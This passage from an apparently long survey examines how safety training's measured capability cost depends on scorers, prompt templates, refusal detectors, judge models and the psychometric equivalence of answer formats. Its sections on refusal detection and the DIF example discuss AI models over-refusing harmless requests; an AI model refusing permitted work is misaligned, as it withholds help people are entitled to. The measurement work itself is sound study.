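Each format has its own scorer, so the same change of style can leave the score unchanged in one format and lower it by many points in another. Forced-choice scoring ignores written text. A rule that searches for a letter or a number can miss an answer in unfamiliar wording, and the software in an agentic task may reject such an answer. On this view, much of the format-by-training interaction comes from the scorers and prompts, and little from the model's abilities.

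### One set of answers, three scores

Scoring rules can produce differences this large. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once, and three extraction rules scored the same saved text. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%. Accepting only a number after a row of hash signs gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for certain phrases or an equals sign, gave 54.6%.

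Training can make a model more or less likely to answer in the form that a scorer requires. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) compares a model's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, at two stages of its training. The scorer required each final answer to be in a typeset box. The share of answers in a box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among the boxed answers barely changed, from 91.1% to 92.6%. The overall score rose by about 35 points, and 95% of that gain came from the increase in boxed answers.

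Some of the unboxed answers may have been wrong or unfinished, since the researchers did not regrade them. The training was also not safety training, and it raised the score. But training that taught a model to stop using boxes could produce an apparent loss as large as this gain.

### Yuan's three kinds of output

Yuan followed a shift of this kind during training and checked how much of the apparent damage was real. Yuan took Qwen3.5-4B, already fine-tuned on questions about company filings, and applied preference optimisation with 549 pairs of responses. In 378 pairs, the preferred response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without its numbers and dates. In the other 171, the preferred response called the right tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on three tasks of 160 questions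 each.

| Task | Required output | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Company, section and date of a filing, as structured data | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Tool call | Name of a tool and its arguments, as structured data | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Routing | One bare label from a list of five | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

These scores come from the tolerant scorer, which treats "1" and "Item 1" as the same answer. The gap between 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% with tolerant matching occurred in the extraction task at a checkpoint partway through training. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors at that checkpoint were correct answers with the section number written in a different style.

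How often the style changed also depended on the seed and on when training stopped. At that checkpoint, the change affected between 3% and 77% of answers across seeds, and the average fell from 37% to 9% by the end of training. A researcher using a strict scorer could therefore have reported either a very large loss or a small one.

Tolerant scoring does not remove the routing loss, however. By the end of training, 10.6% of the routing outputs were not valid labels. The model had begun to invent labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% were valid labels but the wrong ones. Before training, errors of all types totaled only 6.25%, so wrong labels account for at least 19.5 points of the 30-point loss. Late in training, total accuracy recovered slightly because invented labels became less common, even though wrong labels kept increasing.

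The smaller loss on tool calls was also mostly real. Across the eight runs, the model got 45 answers wrong that it had got right before training. In 35, it named the wrong company, in 7 it chose the wrong tool, and only 3 were malformed. *CapTrack* (2026), which breaks the losses from further training into parts, reports something similar for citations. The models still cited sources in the correct format, but the sources were more often wrong.

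Yuan's preference pairs contained no harmful requests or refusals, and Yuan did not test safety, so neither the sizes of the losses nor the ranking of the tasks carries over to safety training. Yuan suggests that routing lost the most because a bare label is least like the long answers that training favoured, but does not claim that three tasks are enough to show this. The tasks also differ in content, so they do not isolate the effect of format.

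The scoring problem probably carries over to safety training, which commonly uses preference optimisation. Safety examples also have a distinctive style. Xie and colleagues' models, for instance, repeated stock safety phrases in their answers to mathematics problems. A strict scorer may count such changes of style as lost ability.

### When a scoring error cancels

An imperfect scorer does not necessarily spoil a before-and-after comparison. Suppose a scorer misses a share m of the correct answers and accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is a, its score is

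a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If m and f stay the same, the change in the score is the true change in accuracy multiplied by (1 − m − f). Such a scorer makes a loss look smaller but cannot create one. If training changes m or f, the score can change even when accuracy does not.

For example, suppose safety training lowers a model's true accuracy from 80% to 74%, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer.

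| Correct answers the scorer misses | Score before | Score after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 74.0% | −6.0 |
| 10% before and after | 72.0% | 66.6% | −5.4 |
| 10% before, 25% after | 72.0% | 55.5% | −16.5 |
| 25% before, 10% after | 60.0% | 66.6% | +6.6 |

If the multiple-choice test has a perfect scorer and the free-response scorer misses 10% of correct answers both before and after training, the false interaction is only 0.6 points. If the free-response scorer misses 10% before training but 25% after, the false interaction is 10.5 points. In the last row, a scoring error makes a real loss look like a gain.

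*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports a scoring error that did not cancel out when models were compared. The prompts asked for the chosen letter on a separate line, but the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of those other options. This penalised wordy models but not terse ones. On one test it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points, which disappeared when the scorer read the requested line instead. Safety training that made a model explain its choices more fully could produce a false loss in the same way.

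### Matched questions, two scoring methods

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) has the most direct comparison of formats. Gringras gave five finished models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered every question in a single call and through a process that combined three answers into one. Using the combined process made little difference to the pooled scores. The table averages over the models and both ways of running them.

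| Test | Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ, on social bias | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Resistance to flattering the user | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% |

Scores on MMLU, the test of ordinary ability, were 9.2 points lower when the questions were open-ended, while scores on the three safety benchmarks were higher. A general tendency for open-ended questions to be harder cannot explain both results.

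The scoring method changed along with the format. A program extracted the letter from each multiple-choice reply, while a Gemini model judged the open-ended answers, with separate instructions for each benchmark. The judge could have raised the safety scores by being lenient or lowered the MMLU score by being strict. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole protocol (question, answer and scoring).

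Some of the MMLU gap arose because three of the 50 questions referred to answer options that the open-ended version omitted. Excluding those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models answered in a single call. The rest may have arisen because the judge was strict, or because recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

The results of *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, have the same ambiguity. Its scorer required an exact match even for some free-text answers, so it marked correct answers wrong if they were worded differently. Failures in one category fell from 168 to 77 after those questions were converted to multiple choice. The conversion removed the penalty for wording but also gave the models a list to choose from, and the two effects could not be separated.

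Gringras compared finished models, not the same model before and after safety training, so the results don't directly measure the safety tax. But they show that a researcher cannot correct for the protocol by subtracting a fixed number of points. On the flattery questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher in open-ended form than in multiple choice, while GPT-5.2 scored only 2.9 points higher. GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models in multiple choice, but Opus was the best in open-ended form.

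### A pronoun marked as an answer

Gringras also found a real case of the extraction error described earlier, in which a scorer mistakes the pronoun "I" for an option letter. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, the scorer fell back on searching for any standalone capital letter. When a reply began with "I can determine that", it recorded the answer as option I, although the question had only options A and B. One framework's replies averaged 765 characters and another's were single letters, so the bug mainly affected the first. The gap between their scores fell from 48 points to 15 when Gringras restricted the search to the letters A to E.

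This kind of error is hard to detect from the scores. Repeating the analysis under many different statistical choices did not reveal it, and Gringras found it only by reading the raw replies.

Even a correct extraction rule leaves some replies unreadable, and how these are scored can determine whether a model's score appears to rise or fall. When Gringras ran Gemini 3 Pro as an agent that could reason and call simple tools, the share of unreadable multiple-choice replies rose from 1.0% to 3.4%. The model's score fell by 1.6 points if those replies were counted as failures but rose by 0.6 points if they were left out.

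### Refusal detectors and judge models

A common shortcut for separating refusals from wrong answers is to search for phrases such as "I cannot". Gringras compared a keyword detector with a judge model on 11,622 responses to harmful requests and to harmless requests that resemble them. Agreement between the two was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The keyword detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek V3.2's handling of borderline requests, the detector showed a fall of 14.2 points and the judge a rise of 3.6. The detector put the rate of information leaks in an agent's intermediate steps at 39.3%, while the judge put it at 4.4%. Both methods supported the remaining finding, that over-refusal fell when a model split its task into parts, by 15.3 points according to the detector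 and 13.7 according to the judge.

These results come from finished models, but the same problem affects any attempt to explain capability loss after safety training. The refusal detector determines how many of the lost points look like withheld answers and how many look like lost ability. An examiner has to identify refusals correctly before choosing how to count them.

Judge models also make errors, especially on text unlike their training data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes small models fine-tuned on ordinary tasks, including ARC, a set of school science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then replied to safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do harm.

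The effect on the measured results was large. For the most accurate version of Qwen-3-8B after ARC training, accuracy on ARC rose from 86.4% to 91.0%, and the share of responses labelled harmful rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers conclude that Llama Guard misclassifies a lack of capability as a lack of safety. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) similarly warns about short, repetitive or broken text. It recommends adding a second, separately trained judge to check whether a response carries out the harmful request.

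Neither study involved safety training, and both examined judges of safety, so they do not measure how well judges mark ordinary answers. The same caution still applies, because if only the trained model produces strange text, the judge's errors on that text affect only the "after" score and cannot cancel out when the two scores are compared.

### The wrong wrapper around the prompt

The prompt can also create a false loss. Chat models use a template, a fixed format that marks where each message begins and who wrote it. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training, with the wrong template. That template came with a widely shared type of copy of the model. Accuracy fell by 4.76 points in multiple choice, scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, and by 5.81 points in free response.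 On questions that required combining two facts, it fell by 8.45 to 10.25 points.

If a researcher used the wrong template for only the safety-trained version of this model, safety training would appear to lower scores by about 5 points in both formats, and the two drops would differ by only 1 point. A template error therefore looks more like a general loss of ability than a loss specific to one format. It could still exaggerate losses on agentic tasks, since many require a model to combine several facts.

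Giving both versions of a model the same prompt can still make the comparison unfair, because training can change which prompt suits the model. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) fine-tuned two families of models on ordinary text and tested them on multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points when every model received the questions as plain text, but by only 1.6 points when each received them in the form that suited it best. Fine-tuning had accustomed the models to a chat format, so the plain-text prompt put them at a disadvantage. About half of the apparent loss came from the prompt, but the rest remained, and only 9 of 96 combinations of model and task scored above the original model.

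Some safety training deliberately changes the prompt format a model is meant to receive. Meta SecAlign, for example, uses a separate type of message for tool results. Testing a model with its intended format better measures what it can do, while ignoring that format shows how it would perform for a developer who installed it without changing their software.

### When the required form is part of the job

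Defenders of strict scoring can reply that producing the required format is part of the capability. If a program expects one of five labels, it cannot use an invented sixth, however well the model understood the request. The hospital system described earlier needs the right drug code as well as the right dose. When a program reads the output, a malformed answer fails the task, so calling the loss an artefact would understate the safety tax.

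This reply is right when the scorer is as strict as the software that will use the answer. A person reading "1" instead of "Item 1" will usually understand it, but a database search for the exact text "Item 1" may find nothing. Only mathematics benchmarks need an answer in a box. Whether a change in wording is a real loss or an artefact can therefore depend on who or what will read the answers, so a researcher has to decide that before choosing a scorer.

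It is still useful to separate errors of form from errors of content, because errors of form are often easier to fix. A line of code can turn "1" into "Item 1". Software could also force Yuan's routing model to choose from the five valid labels. That would eliminate the invented labels, but some of the replacements would be wrong, and it would not correct the 25.8% of outputs that were valid labels but wrong.

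Scoring cannot explain all of the losses reported after safety training. One of Chen and colleagues' models returned an empty reply, which contains no action that any scorer could mark correct. Scoring more plausibly explains some of the losses on exams and mathematics problems, such as the below-chance MMLU-Pro score of one of Xie and colleagues' models. We don't know how much it contributes there, because scoring errors have been measured only in finished models and after other kinds of training. Rescoring the saved replies from before and after safety training with a second scorer would estimate the contribution directly, without any new training.

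## Whether the formats measure the same ability

The formulas for guessing and compounding use the same chance of success, p, for every format, which is valid only if all the formats draw on the same ability. Rescoring can remove marking errors, but it doesn't remove this assumption. If choosing an answer and producing one depend on different abilities, safety training could damage one but not the other, and that alone would make the measured losses differ between formats.

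Psychometricians have tested this assumption in people for decades. *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation* (Messick, 1991) describes the problem as deciding whether scores from different methods have enough in common to count as signs of one trait. Two tests have construct equivalence if they measure the same ability apart from scale and random error, so their scores can differ because one test is harder throughout.

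### Removing the noise from a correlation

The simplest check is to give the same people both formats and correlate their scores. Lucky guesses, careless slips and inconsistent marking pull this correlation below one even when both tests measure the same ability. Psychometricians therefore correct it using each test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers. Write r_xy for the observed correlation and r_xx and r_yy for the two reliabilities. The corrected correlation is

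r_c = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

*An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007) gives typical reliabilities from 3,918 Ohio pupils who answered both kinds of question. In sixth-grade reading, the reliability was 0.75 for multiple choice and 0.70 for written answers. Two such tests of the same ability would correlate at √(0.75 × 0.70) = 0.72. If the observed correlation were 0.65, the corrected one would be 0.65/0.72, or about 0.90. In third-grade mathematics, the reliabilities were only 0.55 and 0.36, so an observed correlation as low as 0.44 would be compatible with a single ability.

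Without the correction, the results can look absurd. Hollingworth and colleagues cite research on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. In that research, the multiple-choice section correlated more strongly with the written section than the written section did with itself. This can happen when both sections measure the same ability but the written one is much less reliable. If the multiple-choice section had a reliability of 0.90 and the written section 0.50, the two would correlate at 0.67, while two versions of the written section would correlate at 0.50.

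The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates that go into it. If an analyst puts the reliability of the sixth-grade written test at 0.55 instead of 0.70, the corrected correlation rises from 0.90 to 1.01. A true correlation can't exceed 1, and the inflated figure would hide a real difference between the formats.

### One factor or two

Factor analysis uses the answers to individual questions. A one-factor model assumes that a single ability explains why people who do well on some questions tend to do well on the others. A two-factor model assigns the multiple-choice questions to one ability and the written questions to another, and estimates the correlation between them. If that correlation is exactly one, the two models are equivalent. The two-factor model always fits at least as well because it can also adjust the correlation, so the analyst has to judge whether the improvement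 is larger than chance would produce.

Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, compared the two models on the AP computer science exam. They split the students at random into two halves, and the one-factor model gave the most parsimonious fit in each. They suggest that the two kinds of question may call on overlapping processes, and that a single course gave the students little opportunity to develop the skills separately. If the second explanation is right, the formats require different skills that happened to be correlated in these students, and some other experience could change one skill more than the other.

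Failing to find a second factor is also weak evidence when the test is short. Hollingworth and colleagues ran a separate check for a second ability in six grades and two subjects, and none of the 12 results was statistically significant. But they note that the check had too little power to detect two abilities correlated at 0.7 on a test of about 20 questions, and their tests had 19 to 23.

### Where equivalence held in people, and where it failed

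Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, changed the format of test questions but kept the content the same. They wrote each of four question sets, two on mathematical reasoning and two on verbal comprehension, as free response, ordinary multiple choice and Coombs multiple choice, in which test takers mark the options they think are wrong. They gave the resulting 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders.

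Traub and Fisher found no evidence that the formats measured different things in mathematics. In verbal comprehension, the free-response version differed from both multiple-choice versions, which agreed with each other. To help explain any effect of format, they had also tested the pupils' recall, recognition memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions, but none of these was related to the leftover factors in the way they expected. The study shows that writing an answer can measure something different from choosing one, but it doesn't identify the difference. With only 199 pupils, it could also have missed a modest difference in mathematics.

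Verbal questions do not always behave this way. *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests GREB* (Ward, 1981) compared one multiple-choice format with three in which people had to produce the answer. For two of the three kinds of question, sentence completion and antonyms, the format made no difference to the pattern of correlations.

Some of these disagreements come from how the questions are written. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) reviews the research and highlights a 2003 synthesis by Rodriguez. He found that the average correlation between formats was close to one when both used the same stem, which is the question without its answer options, and lower when the stems differed. Two later experiments, one on language and one on economics, kept the stems constant and assigned the formats at random. Both concluded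 that the formats were interchangeable as measures. Multiple-choice questions still tend to be easier than questions that require a written answer, but two formats can differ in difficulty and still measure the same ability.

Tests with different stems gave more varied results. In one study that Schult and Sparfeldt cite, correlations between the multiple-choice and written factors ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. At 0.74, each factor accounts for only about 55% of the variation in the other. Rodriguez, quoted by Hollingworth and colleagues, had earlier said that the two formats measure the same behaviour if we write them to do so.

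Schult and Sparfeldt's own study covered two international assessments of fourth-graders, PIRLS in reading and TIMSS in mathematics. They estimated precision from samples of 119,413 and 160,922 children. They also checked how well each format predicted the school grades of the German children in those samples. Scores on both formats correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the correlations differed between formats by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics.

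This is weaker evidence of equivalence than it seems, because two tests can each correlate at 0.5 with grades without correlating with each other at all. Schult and Sparfeldt point out that developers of such assessments also tend to drop questions that fit poorly with the rest. Any question that measured a separate writing skill may therefore have been removed before the real test.

The AP exams raise similar doubts about outside criteria. In a study that Schult and Sparfeldt describe, multiple-choice scores predicted college grades better than written scores did in American history and biology, but not in European history or English. Noise could produce this pattern even if both formats measured the same ability. On the AP chemistry exam, taken by 18,462 students, a written section needed about 20 times as much testing time as multiple choice to give the same information about an average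 student.

In people, there is good evidence that multiple-choice and written questions measure the same ability in mathematics and when both versions share a stem. This is doubtful for verbal comprehension and for written questions that require something the multiple-choice version does not.

### Equal rankings and unequal changes

All this evidence concerns differences between people at one point in time, whereas a safety tax is a change in one model's scores. A correlation near one between two formats does not guarantee that an intervention will change both scores equally.

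Suppose a class takes a spoken history exam and a written one. The students' knowledge of history varies widely, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but their writing skill varies only slightly, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If writing skill affects only the written exam and is unrelated to knowledge, the two scores correlate at 0.98. Suppose every student then injures their writing hand, which lowers each written score by 6 points and doesn't affect the spoken scores. The correlation is still 0.98, because subtracting the same number from every written score doesn't change their order or spacing. The correlation doesn't show how much the written exam depends on writing, because the students differ so little in writing skill.

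School interventions improve performance on some test questions more than others. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis of 45 effects from 30 studies, reports that effects were larger on tests where the benefit varied more from question to question. This variation helped explain why researchers find larger effects on tests they design themselves than on tests designed by others.

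To compare effects across tests with different scales, researchers often divide the change in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. *Variability in the Results of Meta-Analysis* (Nugent, 2017) sets out three conditions that two tests must meet for these standardised effects to be equal. The tests must have construct equivalence, they must be equally reliable, and neither may show differential test functioning, which means that people of equal ability get different expected scores depending on their group. *Gender Bias in Test Item Formats* (Shear) suggests that this happens with boys and girls.

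The formats need to be equally reliable because random error widens the spread of scores, which shrinks any effect measured in units of that spread. A true effect of d becomes d√r_xx, where r_xx is the test's reliability. If an intervention lowers ability by half a standard deviation, a test with a reliability of 0.90 will show a drop of 0.47 standard deviations, and a test with a reliability of 0.60 will show a drop of 0.39. Formats often differ in reliability. Schult and Sparfeldt found that multiple choice was more precise for children near the average in reading and that written questions were more precise for weak and strong readers.

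Nugent used a simulation to test how much the first condition matters. He generated studies comparing five imaginary treatments with a placebo on six imaginary tests, some of which did not measure the same thing as the others. The scores had no random error, so unreliability could not affect the outcome. Including tests without construct equivalence could still change the conclusions of a meta-analysis enough to matter in practice.

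The standardised effect is also a problem for a single language model, because it divides by the spread of scores across test takers and one model has no such spread. A researcher could use the spread across other models, but the size of the effect would then depend on which models were chosen.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

Language models can answer thousands of matched questions, so researchers can compare formats question by question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared them this way on the hardest problems in MATH, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers scored the model's written answers with a rule-based check and compared the results with its choices on a multiple-choice version. Agreement between the two formats was 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the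 right option but did not write the right answer.

Guessing explains some of this but probably not all of it. About 52% of the model's written answers were right. If it also picked the right option on all of those questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, the agreement would be about 0.75. If it could rule out two wrong options on the rest before guessing, the agreement would fall to about 0.48, still well above 0.26. Some of the remaining gap may come from inconsistency, since a model may fail a hard problem on one attempt and solve it on another. The researchers did not report how well repeated attempts in the same format agreed, so the figure cannot be corrected for unreliability as human scores can.

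In a stricter variant, the model saw one option at a time and had to judge each one correctly. Accuracy was then about 50%, almost the same as for written answers, but the agreement between the two was only 0.43. Two formats can therefore have nearly equal average accuracy even when the model solves different problems in each. A safety tax calculated from averages would not show this difference.

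A model may earn part of its multiple-choice score from clues in the answer options rather than from the question. A small model fine-tuned to pick the right answer from the options alone reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. Models do not necessarily use these clues when they can read the question. But if a model does, safety training could weaken its reasoning without changing this part of its score.

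Eltahir and colleagues measure how much accuracy a model gains by eliminating wrong options, without asking for written answers. Their method, answer pooling, mixes the options from several questions about the same passage into one list. With five four-option questions, the model has to match each question to one of 20 options. Each question's wrong options are harder to dismiss because the list also contains the right answers to the other questions. A model that recognises the right answer loses no accuracy, provided no other option in the pool also fits. Any drop in accuracy therefore measures how much the model had gained by elimination.

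Every model scored lower with pooled options on every benchmark. The longer list did not cause the drop. When Eltahir and colleagues kept the list the same length but filled it with right answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well on the reading test as in ordinary multiple choice. Pooling lowered the strongest model's MMLU-Pro score by only about 1 point, so elimination contributed little to that score.

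Pooling still tests recognition, since the answer is always somewhere on the list. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared recognition with recall, which requires the model to produce the answer itself. Models were asked about audio recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours, with each question posed as both multiple choice and free response. A panel of language models graded the written answers. For five commercial models, 39% of written answers earned partial credit. As shares of all matched pairs, the clear passes and failures divided as follows.

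| | Written answer passed | Written answer failed |
|---|---|---|
| Right option chosen | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option chosen | 6% | 15% |

In 19 of the 34 cases (56%) where a written answer clearly failed, the model had still chosen the right multiple-choice option. Clues in the options could account for much of that, since a text model without access to the audio chose correctly 41% of the time. Recognition probably accounts for some of the rest. In one example, all five models picked 08:12 as the time when a customer began to speak, but none could give that time without the options.

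The gap between formats depended on the kind of question. On questions about when something happened, the models' average free-response score was about half their multiple-choice score. On counting questions, where they were already weak, the free-response score was only slightly lower. The fact that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one cannot explain the 6% in the lower left of the table, where models were right in free response but wrong in multiple choice. In one such case, all five models summarised a passage correctly in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option.

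These studies all used models as released, without comparing them before and after safety training. They show that a language model's success at recognising answers can differ from its success at recalling them, even when the content is the same. This is consistent with Rodriguez's synthesis, in which shared stems brought the correlation between formats across people close to one. That correlation depends on people's total scores, whereas the model studies compared success on individual questions. The correlation can also be high when people recognise many answers they cannot recall, as long as those who recognise more also recall more.

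Removing the options also limits which questions researchers can use. In the answer-matching study, people checked whether each question from MMLU-Pro and GPQA had a single answer that a model could reach without seeing the options. More than half did not, and the remaining questions came disproportionately from science and technology. The results on equivalence may therefore not extend to questions that only make sense with their options.

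### What correlations across models can settle

A researcher can test whether two formats measure the same ability by treating models as the test takers and correlating their scores across formats. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* compared the formats on 850 matched pairs of answers from six chatbots. Accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and about 70–71% in free response, but the chatbots ranked in the same order in both. With answer pooling, the rank correlation between formats was 0.87 to 0.97 on text benchmarks.

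Correlations tend to be high when the models tested differ greatly in ability. The six chatbots kept their order even though some lost twice as many points as others in free response. In Eltahir and colleagues' reading test, the rank correlation was 0.97 across all eleven models but 0.70 among the five weakest, whose multiple-choice scores were within about 6 points of one another. The same three models changed places in both calculations, but this lowered the correlation much less in the larger group.

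The lower figure does not prove that the formats measure different abilities, either. Reliability depends on how much the models' true scores differ. If random error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the true scores have a standard deviation of 15, the reliability is 225/229, or 0.98. If the true scores also have a standard deviation of 2, the reliability is 0.50, and two tests of the same ability will correlate at only 0.50. In the reading test, the three models that changed places had pooled scores within about 2 points of one another, a difference that Eltahir and colleagues consider too small to interpret.

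Close scores between models may also help explain why the answer-matching study found changes in rank and the chatbot study did not. The answer-matching study compared 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and several changes in rank were statistically significant. Some open models ranked lower in free response, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on a reasoning model's outputs, while commercial chat models tended to rank higher. The study suggests that developers had optimised the commercial models for conversation. If so, training can alter the relation between scores in the two formats, so the measured safety tax could depend on the format used.

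The correlation across unrelated models can hide what safety training does to a single model, because unrelated models differ far more in general strength than versions of one model do. A correlation of 0.97 across all models on the market would not have predicted that Chen and colleagues' versions of one Llama model could match on MMLU and differ so widely on AgentDojo. A more relevant test would compare many safety-trained models with their own starting versions, using the same content in both formats, and correlate the changes in one format with the changes in the other.

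### What an agentic task adds

The human studies compared choosing an answer with writing one. An agentic task also requires planning, correct tool syntax and persistence after errors, which a short exam question hardly tests.

An agentic task also cannot fully share a stem with a question. If the prompt in the hospital example states the patient's potassium level, the model no longer needs to search for it, and that search is an important part of the task. If the prompt omits the level, the exam version cannot be answered. Researchers can match the calculation in the two versions but not the whole task, so they cannot use the kind of design that produced the highest correlations in people.

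The study of news chatbots gives an idea of how much a single tool can change what a test measures. The chatbots used web search to answer multiple-choice questions about the day's news. A panel of language models classified their 1,497 errors:

- 71.5% came from failing to find relevant material or from relying on a source that reported different details.
- 9.2% came from malformed answers.
- 3.3% came from misreading a correct source.

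The questions were still multiple choice, but answering correctly depended mostly on finding the right page. Without search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The errors come from finished chatbots, so we can't tell from them whether safety training affects searching and reading differently.

A question and an agentic task can be partly equivalent. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of calculating a dose correctly, a 95% chance of writing every request correctly and a 95% chance of continuing to the end of the task. If these are independent, it completes 72% of tasks. If safety training lowers the chance of continuing to the end to 60% and changes nothing else, the completion rate falls to 46%, while the score on the matching free-response question stays at 80%.

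Even so, question scores and task scores might correlate strongly across unrelated models, because a model that calculates well usually handles tools well too. The formats also share some requirements, so a model that can't calculate a dose will fail in both. But performance on the requirements specific to the task can change separately, and Li and Zhao's models seem to have failed on those, since they refused or wrote unusable first actions.

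### How equivalence changes the reading of a loss

Suppose safety training lowers a model's score by 12 points in free response and by 2 points on four-option versions of the same questions. If both formats measure the same ability and the model guesses at random on questions it can't answer, the multiple-choice score should have fallen by 9 points. Something other than lost ability must then explain the 7-point difference. The model may refuse to write some answers that it still selects when they are listed as options, or the free-response scorer may mark correct answers wrong because of their new style.

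If the formats measure different abilities, the same figures could be accurate. The model may have become worse at producing correct answers while still recognising them. There would then be no single safety tax to estimate, and the average of the two losses, 7 points, would describe neither ability. Someone who needs written answers could not rely on a good multiple-choice score. However, refusals and faulty scoring can also lower the free-response score while leaving the multiple-choice score nearly unchanged, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

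The explanation to try first should depend on the content. For mathematics questions with a shared stem, the human evidence favours a single ability, so a large unexplained difference between formats is a reason to check the scoring and refusals before concluding that the model has lost a separate skill. The low agreement on the MATH problems is a reason to be cautious about applying that evidence to models. For specific facts such as dates and times, it is plausible from the start that a model has lost recall but not recognition.

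Under partial equivalence, matched questions should predict only some of the loss on agentic tasks. If the questions show a 3-point loss and compounding turns that into 10 points on the task, the other 20 points of a 30-point drop would have to come from planning, tool use, persistence, refusals and the scorer. Those 20 points should not be read as lost knowledge of medicine or mathematics, but they still matter when exam scores hold up, because planning and persistence are also abilities, and the user needs them to get the potassium ordered.

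## Whether questions work differently for a safety-trained model of equal ability

Correlations and factor analysis compare whole tests, but psychometricians can also examine one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when equally able test takers from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose safety-trained models match equally able models without safety training on multiple-choice questions but do worse on written ones. The written questions then show DIF, and the difference in DIF between the formats is a format-by-training interaction.

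### Impact, DIF and bias

Two groups can score differently on a question that has no DIF. Suppose a weak model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and a strong model has a 90% chance, with or without safety training. If 300 of 400 models without safety training are strong but only 100 of 400 safety-trained models are, the first group scores 82.5% and the second 67.5%. This 15-point gap comes entirely from the difference in ability, and psychometricians call it "impact".

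Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, works through a mathematics test of 31 questions taken by 755 female and 745 male students. On eight questions, the male students scored more than 5 points higher. After Briggs matched the students by total score, only two of the eight showed more than negligible DIF. One question outside the eight also did, although its raw gap was only 3 points, and it favoured the female students.

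Calling a question biased is a stronger claim than saying it shows DIF, because DIF can have a legitimate cause. If safety training made models worse at looking up drug codes, the hospital order would show DIF compared with questions about doses alone. The task would still be fair, because a hospital needs the code as well as the dose.

### The item response curve

An item response curve gives the chance of a correct answer to one question at each level of ability. It is simplest to write in log-odds. If z is the test taker's ability and P the chance of a correct answer, a common version is

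ln(P/(1 − P)) = az + d

where d is the easiness of the question and the slope a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, add a term for group membership:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = az + d + γx

Here x would be 0 for a model without safety training and 1 for a safety-trained one. If γ is zero, the question has no DIF. If γ is −1, a safety-trained model has a 27% chance of answering correctly when a model of equal ability without safety training has a 50% chance.

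This is uniform DIF, in which one group has the advantage at every level of ability. In Briggs's illustration, both groups' curves have a slope of 1.2, but the question is 0.8 units harder for one group. At average ability, the groups have a 50% and a 28% chance of answering correctly. Two units higher, they have a 92% and an 81% chance.

In non-uniform DIF, the two groups' curves have different slopes, and which group is more likely to succeed can depend on ability. Briggs illustrates this with slopes of 1.5 and 0.6. At two units below average ability, the group with the steeper curve has a 5% chance of success and the other group has a 23% chance. At two units above average, the chances are 95% and 77%.

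Safety training could also produce a gap that widens with ability but always runs in the same direction. If it made every model refuse a harmless chemistry question 20% of the time, a strong model's chance of answering correctly would fall from 95% to 76%, and a weaker model's from 30% to 24%. In log-odds, the stronger model would lose 1.8 units and the weaker one 0.3.

### The Mantel-Haenszel method

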